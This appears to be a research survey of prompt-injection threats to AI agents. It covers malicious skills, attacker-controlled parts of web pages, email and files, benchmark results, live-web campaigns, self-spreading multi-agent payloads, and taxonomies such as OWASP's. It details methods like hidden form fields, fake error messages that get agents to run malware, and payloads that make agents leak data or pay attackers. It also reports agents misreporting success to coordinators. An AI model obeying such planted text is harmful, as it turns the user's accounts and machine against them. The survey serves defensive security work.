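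Pandey and colleagues used language models to review every file in each skill. The models classified 206 skills as malicious and 132 as suspicious, together 5.4% of the sample. Human reviewers read 140 of the skills classified as benign and found no threats, but the team had not yet measured how many of the flagged skills were false alarms. The sample left out the most popular skills and those nobody used, so 5.4% is not an estimate for the marketplaces as a whole.

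The 20% figure comes from one campaign, ClawHavoc, which put 1,184 malicious packages on the ClawHub registry in February 2026, roughly a fifth of the skills listed there (*SkillGate*). *MalSkillBench* (2026) likewise traces most of the 703 malicious skills it collected from ClawHub to a few large campaigns. Attackers republish the same skill under new names, and *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counts each copy separately in its 76 confirmed cases. A marketplace's share of malicious skills can therefore jump when one attacker uploads many copies, and it is a poor estimate of the chance that a given user installs one.

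*MalSkillBench* describes a malicious skill called project-init that needed to run only once. After that, every new session of the agent fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never invoked the skill again.

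## How much of a web page, inbox or shared file does an attacker control?

A tool's provider can write everything the tool returns, but a web page usually has several authors, most of whom control only part of it. On a product page, the shop sets the layout, the seller writes the description, customers add reviews and an advertising network supplies the ads. A test in which the attacker writes the whole page therefore measures a different threat from one in which the attacker writes a single review.

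### Five kinds of writer

The table shows what five kinds of writer can typically do. Individual sites and services differ.

| Writer | Can change | Cannot change | What must happen before the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Everything on the page, including hidden text, form fields and scripts | Other sites | The agent visits the page, for example from a search result or a link |
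| Commenter or reviewer | Their own post, sometimes with a title or link | The layout, form fields and other people's posts | The agent opens the page and reads as far as the post |
| Advertiser | The advert and the page it links to | The text around the advert | The site shows the advert, and the agent's software does not discard it |
| Email sender | The subject, body, attachments and displayed name | Other messages and the mail program | The agent lists the inbox or opens the message |
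| Co-editor of a file | Any text in the file, including other people's | Files that nobody has shared with them | The user asks about the file, or a search returns it |

Ordinary users can often write in several places on a website. *MUZZLE* (2026), an automated tool for attacking web agents, found 44 working attacks across four web applications. Its entry points included the titles and bodies of posts, the titles and descriptions of listings, and replies to both, which let a stranger add text to a page that somebody else started.

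When one screen shows text from several people, the agent has to tell them apart. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) tests this with comments buried in a discussion. The agent acts for the page's owner and sees text from both a legitimate author and an attacker. A single integrity label for the whole page would treat the two authors alike.

There is less evidence about advertisers. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database* describes "cross-site prompting", in which a web agent mistakes text in a review, seller listing, advert or embedded content for instructions. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports the team's first observed case of someone using planted text to get past an AI system that reviews adverts. That case does not show that adverts can steer a shopper's agent.

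### What the agent sees of a page

An agent's software has to turn a page into something the model can read. It can pass on the raw HTML, which is the page's source code, or strip out the code and keep the words. It can use the accessibility tree, a structured list of headings, links, buttons and labels that browsers build for screen readers. It can also take a screenshot. Each choice exposes different parts of the page:

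| Where the attacker's text is | Raw HTML | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visible comment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once in view |
| Text moved off-screen or made transparent | Yes | Usually | Usually | No |
| A label for screen readers | Yes | Rarely | Yes | No |
| An HTML comment or page metadata | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Words in an image that has no text description | No | No | No | Yes |

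An attacker can use a hidden label to influence an agent that reads the accessibility tree, but not one that relies on screenshots alone. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 68 open-source web-agent projects and found that 67.7% could represent pages as structured text and 39.8% could use screenshots or rendered layouts. Some could do both, which exposes them to hidden text as well as words in images.

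Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *EIA*, showed that an attack's effect can depend on which form of the page the model receives. They attacked SeeAct, an agent that works in two stages. In the first, the model looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as typing the recipient's name. In the second, it also receives the HTML and picks the field to type into. The researchers added a transparent field labelled as the right place for that information. The first stage was unaffected, but in the second the agent often typed the user's details into the false field.

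The transparent field never captured the user's entire request, because the first stage determines what to type from the screenshot, which looked normal. When Liao and colleagues raised the opacity from zero to 20%, making the text faintly visible, the attack captured the full request in up to 16% of cases with GPT-4V. It still failed with the two other models, probably because they were worse at reading text in images.

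Adding a screenshot matters less for text that is already visible. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a copy of Google Calendar. The attack succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the accessibility tree alone and in 11 of 105 with a screenshot added, a difference that could easily be chance.

An attacker can also control part of a page's address, even if they cannot write anything on the page itself. Browsers do not send the part of an address after the "#" to the site's server, but many agents show the model the full address. Someone who can post a link can therefore put a payload after the "#", and it enters the model's context when the agent follows the link.

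### A whole page or a single post

Liao and colleagues assume that the attacker is a malicious developer at the website or has tampered with a code library the site uses. That attacker can add form fields and scripts anywhere on the page but does not know the user's task. The researchers tested 177 steps from tasks on real websites in which the user had to enter personal information. They placed the false field at eight positions relative to the genuine one:

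| Position of the false field | Mean ASR, three models | Highest ASR, GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the page | 24% | 55% |
| Just above the genuine field | 39% | 70% |
| Just below the genuine field | 23% | 66% |
| Bottom of the page | 6% | 18% |

The researchers suggest that a field just above the genuine one works best partly because the model reads it first. Position therefore matters even when the whole page reaches the model. A commenter may have a worse position than the site owner, because comments usually sit below the main content.

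In *WASP*, a benchmark for web agents, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) object to tests that give the attacker this much control, because somebody who controls a shop's checkout form can collect every visitor's card number without hijacking an agent. Liao and colleagues accept that ordinary malicious scripts can steal details typed into a page, but they reply that the user's full request never appears in the form, so a site can obtain it only by manipulating the agent. By that reasoning, the 16% result is better evidence of a new danger than the 70% one.

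Later tests suggest that the false field can work without the planted instruction. Wu and colleagues adapted pages from *EIA* and included cases with no injected text. SeeAct performed the unsafe action in 50.0% of these cases and 49.4% of those with an injected instruction. Similarly, an agent choosing a course might fill in a credit-card field only because the page contains one. A site owner can add such a field but a reviewer cannot, so these results are little evidence of what a reviewer could achieve.

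*WASP* gives the attacker only an ordinary user's powers. Its agents work on copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and Reddit, a discussion forum. The attacker can create posts, comments and GitLab issues, but cannot change the layout, add pop-ups or edit other people's comments. The user asks the agent to do something simple, such as post a comment or upvote. The attacker's 21 goals include deleting a project, changing the user's email address and adding the attacker as a project's owner.

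The attacker still has one unrealistic advantage in the main tests, where the payload mentions the user's exact task. A stranger posting on GitLab would have to guess that task.

### Diverted agents and completed attacks

Evtimov and colleagues measure success in two ways. The intermediate rate counts runs in which the agent abandons the user's task to follow the attacker, as judged by a language model. The end-to-end rate counts only runs in which the attacker's goal is complete, which a program checks from the final state of the site. Each agent faced 84 cases. The table shows four of the configurations without an added warning in the system prompt:

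| Model | View of the page | Agent diverted | Attacker's goal completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree and marked screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | Accessibility tree | 85.7% | 16.7% |

Most diverted agents failed to finish the attacker's task, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security through incompetence". They labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that it often clicked irrelevant parts of the page even when its reasoning showed that it was trying to help the attacker. This protection is unlikely to last, since attackers diverted o1 most often and it was also the most successful of these agents at completing their goals.

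The choice of measure can change the apparent risk by a factor of five or more. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* counts every diverted run as a successful attack, which is cautious and suits a test of whether a defence keeps the attacker's text away from the model. The end-to-end rate, which counts only completed attacks, is closer to the harm done, but it makes an agent look safer if it is too incompetent to finish the attacker's task.

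Wu and colleagues try to avoid crediting an agent with resisting an attack that it was simply unable to carry out. They pair each attack with a harmless task that needs the same clicks and typing, and if the agent fails both, they leave the case out of the attack success rate. Across six configurations of open-source agents and seven models, the rate was 32.55%. It was lower for two commercial systems, at 16.85% for Claude Computer Use and 15.14% for Gemini Computer Use.

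A low rate on *WASP* may also mean that the agent never read the payload. As *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out, an agent can comment on an issue without reading the description that contains the payload. In the paper's stronger version, the agent must read the description because it has to post one of two comments depending on whether the description mentions critical data loss. This version also replaces the benchmark's conspicuous issue title, "A note from a gentleman thief".

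*ceLLMate* (2025), which proposes a sandbox for browser agents, raises the further problem that *WASP*'s fixed payloads have become too weak to test defences against newer models. The paper instead assumes that the attacker has already taken over the agent, and runs scripts that carry out each of the 12 GitLab goals directly. This tests whether the sandbox can stop the harmful actions, but not how often a comment could cause them.

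### Profile sections and the user's request

Korgul and colleagues examined how the effect of where a payload is placed interacts with the wording of the user's request. Their benchmark, TRAP, uses copies of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks a planted button or link that leads to the attacker's site. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 25% of runs, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

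A single click is a weak standard for a successful attack, since it may do no harm. But it can begin a two-stage attack like the one Greshake and colleagues described, in which a short payload leads the agent to a page the attacker controls. Korgul and colleagues cite a demonstration against ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's web agent, in which text in a GitHub issue led the agent to an attacker's site, where the agent disclosed private data.

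In the test on the LinkedIn copy, the user wants to know whether a candidate may work in the European Union. One version of the request tells the agent to check the "About" section of the candidate's profile, and the other mentions only the profile. The results combine three open-weight models:

| Location of the payload | Who normally writes there | ASR, request names "About" | ASR, request names only the profile |
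|---|---|---|---|
| Random post in the feed | Any member | 1% | 4% |
| Candidate's post in the feed | The candidate | 7% | 9% |
| "About" section | The candidate | 59% | 52% |
| Recommendations | Other members | 20% | 29% |

Naming a section seems to draw the agent towards it and away from the others, although most of the differences are small. The person being checked controls the most effective location, and a stranger posting in the feed has almost no chance of success. The exact rates are uncertain, because the paper's separate figures for the three models average only 27% and 21% for the "About" section, but the order of the four locations is the same in both sets of figures.

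TRAP also gives its attackers some control over the page's code. It replaces ordinary text with text that contains a working button or link, but many real sites remove buttons from users' posts. An attacker limited to links would have done much worse. In a controlled test on the Gmail copy, buttons succeeded in 46% to 66% of cases and links in 6% to 9%.

### Inboxes, calendars and shared files

An email sender has an advantage over a commenter, because the message arrives in a place the agent regularly checks. The attack may work even if the agent never opens the message. In one TRAP run, DeepSeek-R1 clicked the planted button in a message preview, reasoning that the button would reveal the rest of the content. In another, GPT-5 scrolled through an email six times before clicking. A sender who wants to reach agents that only skim the inbox would put the payload in the subject or the first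 line.

Email also allows more formatting than most comment boxes, so a sender can hide text from the human recipient. Korgul and colleagues cite a case where invisible white text in a Gmail message manipulated Google's Gemini. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that such attacks may be possible without any direct input from the user. An email can also enter a retrieval index and be retrieved when the user asks about something unrelated, as in EchoLeak.

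The Cloud Security Alliance describes an attack shown at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, in which a single request to summarise an inbox led Claude in Chrome to leak the user's Gmail and share their Google Drive. If the sharing included permission to edit, an attacker who could previously only send the victim email could now change the victim's files.

Someone who sends a calendar invitation can also guess what the user will ask. An invitation called "Dinner & Movie" will probably lead to a request for the details of that event. Korgul and colleagues placed payloads in an event's location field, then changed a few words to match such a request, for example by offering access to "the event details" instead of "the content". Successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 in 210 runs. They had picked one of the most vulnerable tasks, so the increase may be smaller for other tasks.

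A co-editor has the most control over a single file, because they can rewrite what other people wrote. If the retailer's staff and an outside supplier can both edit a returns policy, the supplier could change a rule after a manager has approved it, and the support assistant would read the new rule under the manager's name. An integrity label that lists everyone who can edit the file would show that the supplier could have changed it, which a label based on the file's owner would not.

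### Planted instructions on the live web

In the two campaigns that Zscaler found in 2026, the attackers ran the websites and so had full control of their content. Mascellino reports that they manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages. They hid the instructions by moving text off-screen or putting it in JSON-LD, a format for page metadata that software can read but people do not see. One site imitated the documentation of a Python code library and contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for agents to treat the imitation as the authoritative site.

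Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 models, and four of them made the payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but only when they did not have the real one for comparison. These tests measure what happens after an agent arrives at the page. SC Media reports that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested, which is some evidence that few agents outside the tests, if any, paid that amount to that wallet.

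Google searched for planted instructions on a much larger scale, using Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. It scanned ordinary HTML first and left social media for a later study. Most initial matches were harmless, since many research papers and security articles quote prompt injections. The team used Gemini and human reviewers to remove these cases, according to SecurityWeek. The remaining matches included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine manipulation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks.

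The number of malicious prompt injections on web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google, which describes most people who write injections as individuals running experiments or pranks, without the advanced methods in recent research. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

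The security company Forcepoint also searched the live web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Some payloads were hidden in HTML comments and page metadata, which many agents would never receive because extracted text, accessibility trees and screenshots usually leave them out.

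Counts like these can show where people plant instructions, what they want and whether the practice is spreading. They cannot show how often the attacks succeed, because a web archive does not record agents' visits. A 32% rise also does not show how common such pages are. Google searched for known patterns, so it may have missed new kinds of payload, and a public archive contains no private inboxes or shared files. The field evidence is therefore strongest for site owners, and there is almost none for email senders or co-editors.

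### Triggering a request without writing it

An attacker can sometimes start an agent without controlling any of the text it reads. In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security published research on such an attack against Claude for Chrome, in which the attacker supplies another browser extension that the user has installed, with access to claude.ai.

Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks that a user can start with a click on claude.ai. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the software checks whether the requested task is one of the nine but not whether a person made the click. Another extension can use code to create the expected button and click it. The browser marks such clicks as artificial, but Claude for Chrome ignores the mark. Manifold triggered a task with six lines of code.

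Constantin reports that the tasks can make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. According to TechRadar, Manifold told Anthropic about the problem on 21 May, and version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, still had it. The flaw had a severity score of 7.7 out of 10 under the default settings and 9.6 if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. The six-line test confirmed that a forged click works, but the click alone does not send any data to the attacker.

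The fixed list stops the attacker from adding any text to the request, so no new instructions get in. To that extent, Brauchler's advice that a choice from a fixed list can safely cross a trust boundary holds. But the choice can still be dangerous when every option uses the victim's private accounts. An attacker who had also sent the victim an email could, in principle, use the forged click to decide when Claude reads that email.

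## When do other agents' messages count as attacker-controlled?

The support assistant delegates research to a second agent and acts on its reports. An attacker can influence a message between agents by running the agent that sends it, by planting text that an honest agent reads and repeats, or by altering the message on its way. The receiving agent may see the same words each time, but it can check different things about them:

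| Case | What the attacker controls | Evidence the receiving agent can have | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider runs the sending agent | Every message, and how the agent describes itself | A verified identity | Whether the message is true and the sender has any right to ask |
| An honest agent repeats hostile text | The text it read, as far as that survives paraphrasing | A verified identity, perhaps with a record of what the agent read | Which sentences came from the attacker |
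| Someone alters messages in transit | The content, order and delivery of messages on one link | A valid signature, if the agents sign messages | Whether anyone held a message back |

### What a verified sender proves

A courier company might run an agent that contacts the retailer's support assistant about lost parcels. If the retailer's software verifies the sender, that identifies who is asking for a refund. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) points out that only authorisation records can establish whether the sender is allowed to receive the refund.

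Many systems do not verify the sender. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents often rely on the conversation and on role descriptions to tell who is writing, and an attacker can imitate both. In one run reported in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a coordinating agent saw misleading labels for its sub-agents' model families. It let the sub-agent labelled as its own family execute commands and limited the one that really belonged to that family to inspection. This was a single run, so it does not show how common the mistake is.

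Signatures would prevent impersonation, but a dishonest agent can sign a false message with its own key. *PCM* (2026) considers an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order. In the paper's proposed protocol, a separate service that the requesting agent cannot control records and signs that agent's tool calls. The receiving agent could check that the payment system really reported a double charge. This also helps with honest agents, because language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred. But a signed record of a page fetch proves only that the agent fetched the page, whose text may still be hostile.

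An honest agent can therefore pass every identity check while repeating an attacker's words. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey of agent attacks lists an open message channel and weak authentication as typical preconditions for attacks on multi-agent systems, but an attack through text that an honest agent repeats requires neither. Under the label rule for model outputs, the research agent's report is only as trustworthy as the least trusted page the agent read.

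An attacker who intercepts messages between agents can change their text. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) also lists omitting warnings, reordering messages and relaying only some of them. A signature exposes altered text, but the agents would also have to number their messages to notice a missing one. Customers and website owners rarely have the access needed to intercept messages. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) notes that agents in many systems communicate through function calls or between processes, so an attacker would probably have to break into the machine. Interception is more plausible when agents run on different companies' servers.

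### How a message gets its role

The application chooses each message's role, so one agent's words can reach another under different roles. Applications commonly deliver a sub-agent's assignment as a user message, because the sub-agent has no other user, and return its report as a tool output, because the delegating agent delegates through a tool call like any other.

A sentence can therefore gain authority as it moves through a system. Suppose the research agent writes a report that quotes a web page's instruction to refund an order. The support assistant receives the report as a tool output. If the assistant then copies the instruction into an assignment for a payments agent, that agent receives it as a user's instruction. In a group chat, a stranger's message can reach an agent directly as a user's instruction, as in the agent that Zhao and colleagues tested for LivePI.

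OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool messages no authority of their own, which covers the report but does little to protect the payments agent. The May 2024 version, quoted in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, also treats instructions in quoted text and attachments only as information by default. These rules apply equally to a document and a sub-agent's report if both arrive as tool outputs. But once the support assistant has turned the sentence into an assignment, it reaches the payments agent with a user's authority and nothing marks it as quoted.

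Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is organized around parties rather than message types. The Decoder reports that it lists Anthropic, the operators who build on Claude, and end users as Claude's principals. Tool results and documents are not principals, and a sender does not become one just by being an AI agent. But software can put another agent in the user's position, and Claude would then have to work out whose wishes the agent's message represents.

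A system has to give agents' messages some authority, because a sub-agent that ignored every assignment would be useless. Delegation is becoming a standard part of products. OpenAI, for example, offers a beta feature in which a root agent, running on a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, assigns work to several sub-agents in parallel and combines their results.

It is safer to limit what an assignment can authorise. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a failure in which a user asks an agent only to summarise invoices in an inbox. The agent reads a hostile email that requests a payment and passes the request to a finance sub-agent without saying that the user's permission was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can identify its caller but has no way to detect that an email prompted the call. This is the confused deputy problem,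 in which someone tricks a program into using its privileges on their behalf.

The finance agent is unlikely to catch the error by itself, since models are generally not trained to question the authority behind a prompt, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) therefore separates the right to send a message from the right to approve an action and the ability to perform it. In its model, software at the tool checks proof of approval. The research agent could then send the payments agent any text, but the refund tool would still require approval from, say, the employee.

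### Payloads that copy themselves

An attacker who reaches one agent may want to reach others that never read outside content. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied payloads that make each agent copy the whole payload into its output, which the next agent then receives. They built chains in which the first agent read an email, PDF or web page and later agents planned, summarised and edited. They combined 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, malware links and manipulated content) and tested data theft separately.

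When every agent could see the full message history, self-copying payloads succeeded about 14% more often than ordinary ones with GPT-4o, and about three times as often with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Copying was less useful for data theft, where several agents had to find the data, pass it on and write code to send it out. With more than three agents, the ordinary payload did slightly better, probably because copying gave each agent more to do.

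The difference was clearer when each agent saw only messages from its predecessors. Success rates for self-copying payloads fell by about 20%, because a single agent that failed to repeat the payload broke the chain. Ordinary payloads rarely got past the second agent. Restricting which messages each agent sees therefore helps, but it did not stop the attack.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs and saved memories. They infected one agent by overriding its system instructions. The payload reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after about 5 turns and all 50 in the largest after about 11. This spread depended on a flaw in the memory system, which had a language model rate each memory's importance from 1 to 10. The payload included a request for the top rating, and GPT-4o gave it a 10. Without that request, the average rating was 1.94 and the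 infection died out after about three turns. The speed of spread therefore reflects this memory design as much as agents' tendency to follow each other's instructions.

Putting the sending agent's name in front of each message reduced the attack success rate by only 5%, though it worked much better alongside other defences. A name in plain text is weak evidence of who wrote a message, because an attacker can write one too. Ye and colleagues found that simply stating that the following text comes from the user can affect which role a model assigns to it.

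### Honest agents that run hostile code

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, assumed that the attacker controls a file or web page but none of the agents. Their payloads imitated error messages. When a user asks the system to read the file, the file-reading agent reports, as an error, that the file must be run as a program before anyone can view it. The coordinating agent treats this as a normal obstacle and asks a third agent to run the file, which gives the attacker access to the computer.

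The researchers tested three popular frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, repeating each variant ten times. In the main web test, attacks succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials on average, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. These averages are approximate. For one AutoGen configuration, the paper gives an average of 58%, but the rates for the four models average about 77%.

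GPT-4o never ran the hostile code when the user openly asked for it, but multi-agent systems using GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web tests. Dividing the work among agents may explain much of this gap, since no single agent had to carry out an obviously malicious request from start to finish. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings about the danger into the code but reported success to the coordinating agent, which then told it to run the code. A safety check inside one agent protects the system only if the result reaches the agent that decides whether to proceed.

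Older prompt-injection texts succeeded in 0% to 1% of tests on the same systems. Triedman and colleagues conclude that they found a new kind of attack, which targets coordination between agents. The transcripts are consistent with this, but the old and new payloads differed in wording, and both entered through outside content. The comparison therefore shows that fake errors work far better than the older texts, but not how much the relay between agents added.

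### Messages altered in transit

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can read and alter the messages sent to one agent. The attacker knows the task but not the system's setup, and has no access to any other agent, link or tool. The attacker uses a separate language model to read each intercepted message, judge how well the last attempt worked and write a new instruction for the victim.

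The attack succeeded in more than 40% of cases in every main configuration, but its success rate depended heavily on how the agents were arranged. When the goal was to change answers to biology questions in AutoGen, the rate was 93.1% for a chain of three agents and 43.9% for three agents that could all talk to each other. The discussion gave the other agents a chance to object. Targeting the third speaker instead of the second removed that protection and raised the rate to 95.3%.

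Two systems that imitate software companies also gave very different results. In MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain, the attack inserted unwanted code in at least 75% of cases, whichever agent the researchers targeted. In ChatDev, it never worked through the agents playing the chief executive and chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases through the two agents directly involved in coding. He et al. attribute the failures to ChatDev's fixed goals and outputs for each phase.

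These rates apply to an attacker who keeps revising the text while the agents work. The owner of a web page that the research agent reads usually cannot do this.

### Do models trust other agents more than documents?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, testing whether 18 models would install malware when the instruction came from the user, a retrieved document, or another agent that had read such a document. For each route, they combined two persuasive messages with three versions of the command to make six prompts, and ran each prompt up to three times. They called a model vulnerable if any run succeeded.

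By that standard, every model was vulnerable to another agent, and the paper concludes that models treat their peers as inherently trustworthy. But one success in up to 18 runs is a low bar, and it hides how often each route worked. Adding up the paper's detailed results for all 18 models and six prompts gives a smaller difference:

| Source of the instruction | Vulnerable models | Successful combinations of model and prompt |
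|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

Models also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Nine complied with more of the prompts when the command came from another agent than when it came from a document. Claude 4 Opus, for example, complied with five rather than one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with five rather than none. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large, complied with fewer when the command came from another agent, and four showed no difference.

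The two tests used the same malware but different surrounding text, although the paper describes the payloads as identical. In the document test, the model read the command together with a message in odd spelling or with demands to ignore what it knew. In the multi-agent test, the first agent passed on only the bare command, so the second agent never saw the most suspicious part of the text. A model that refused the command in the document but obeyed it when it came from another agent may have been reacting to the difference in wording.

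The system prompts also differed. In the multi-agent test, the prompt told the model that other agents would call on it to complete operations. Following their requests was therefore part of its assigned task, so its compliance is weak evidence that it trusts other agents in general.

In a further test, Lupinacci and colleagues gave three models a tool meant only for checking network connections, and the ranking of the attack routes reversed. All three models ran the attacker's command when it came from the user or a document, but none did when another agent sent it, because the receiving agent extracted the network address and dropped the rest. With a more flexible file-search tool, the attack through another agent worked on all three. The receiving agent's tools and how it interpreted its task could therefore matter more than who sent the message.

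The other experiments cannot settle the question either. Lee and Tiwari compared payloads with different instructions, Triedman and colleagues compared different templates, and in the study by He and colleagues, an intercepting model wrote new text for each exchange. A fair test would keep the words, tools and system prompt the same and vary whether the text appeared as a document or as another agent's report. It would also have to vary the role label separately, since a report delivered as a user message might succeed because of its label.

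*The Compliance Gap* (2026) comes closer to such a design. It tested ordinary instructions about how to carry out a task, rather than attacks. Across 192 sessions, an instruction's position, such as the system prompt, user message or tool layer, explained about 9% of the variation in compliance, and its content mattered four times as much. Still, compliance was 26% for instructions in the tool layer, against 55% in the comparison condition. The experiment had no condition in which another agent gave the instruction.

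Evidence suggests that the newest models do not trust other agents unconditionally. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave Fable, Gemini and Sol impossible tasks, in some cases with information about what other agents had done or with a forged authorisation. Fable did not treat other agents' behaviour as permission, Gemini treated it as a security matter, and Sol largely disregarded it. Sol did take the forged authorisation seriously as a conflict over who was in charge, and giving it more freedom with its tools had the largest effect in that condition. A report of what other agents did puts less pressure on a model than a direct assignment, so these models might still obey another agent that appeared to have the right to instruct them.

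## How do published threat taxonomies classify these inputs?

Published taxonomies classify the same input differently because they sort attacks by different things, such as the attacker's abilities, the type of risk or the part of the agent attacked. For example, if the research agent copies a hostile sentence from a web page into its report and the sentence reaches the support assistant's context, a security team could call this an indirect prompt injection, insecure communication between agents or an attack on the coordination layer. Each category implies a different repair, so the team's choice can determine who has to fix the problem.

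### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers machine learning in general, from image classifiers to chatbots. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that generate text or images, the attacker's goals are to disrupt the service (availability), make it serve the attacker's aims (integrity), obtain private information (privacy), or get around restrictions on its use (misuse). The attacker's knowledge of the model's internals ranges from complete ("white-box") to almost none ("black-box").

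The taxonomy lists four attacker capabilities: controlling training data, changing the model itself, sending it queries, and controlling resources that it reads at run time. In the support assistant's inventory, nearly every input that an outsider can write to falls under resource control. The term makes clear what access an attack needs, but it doesn't distinguish a ticket from a web page.

Resource control makes indirect prompt injection possible. Vassilev and colleagues list this attack under availability, integrity and privacy because it can serve different goals. They count knowledge-base poisoning among its techniques, along with emails that get an assistant to send similar emails to the user's contacts. Their short section on agents mentions memory only as a feature an agent may have, so the scheme has no standard way to record that a payload stayed in saved notes for three weeks before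 it took effect.

### Ranked risks and attack techniques

OWASP publishes ranked lists of ten risks, which developers can use as checklists. OWASP (2026) released the latest list for language-model applications in August. Prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency was sixth in the 2025 edition, so a label such as "LLM06" is ambiguous without a year.

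OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents on 9 December 2025. The table takes its definitions from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk by the list's co-lead, and its incidents from the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

| Category | What it covers | Incident in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
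| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools harmfully | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses credentials or roles that it should not have | – |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Tools, prompts, models or outside agents are poisoned or fake | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
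| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Retrieval stores, memory or the context contain false material | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages | – |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | – |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | – |
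| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose | Replit |

The ten categories overlap because they are based on different criteria. ASI04 concerns where a component came from, ASI05 what the agent did, and ASI08 how far the damage spread. OWASP lists EchoLeak as a goal hijack (ASI01), but the hostile email reached Copilot through a search of stored mail, and Sotiropoulos includes retrieved content under both ASI01 and ASI06. *OWASP ASI01*, by the security vendor Galileo, reserves ASI06 for persistent corruption of stored context. That distinction doesn't settle how to classify EchoLeak, because an indexed email persists until somebody deletes it.

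The scope of ASI10 is also unclear. Galileo limits it to agents that drift without an attacker, but Sotiropoulos includes agents that go wrong after repeated injections or because of compromised components.

OWASP also has a list for tool servers, the *MCP Top 10*, now in beta. It lists tool poisoning (MCP03), tampering with software dependencies (MCP04), and prompt injection through contextual payloads (MCP06) as separate risks. This helps distinguish attacks by a tool's provider from attacks by a stranger whose text the tool returns.

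MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the US non-profit MITRE, groups attack techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate aims, such as gaining access or stealing data. One incident can therefore have several entries in sequence. ATLAS has techniques for prompt injection, poisoned retrieval stores and supply-chain compromise. *Agentic & Infrastructure Attacks*, a list on a personal website, also cites the ATLAS technique AML.T0080, which has separate sub-techniques for manipulating an agent's memory and injecting text into a conversation thread.

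### Payloads, layers and time

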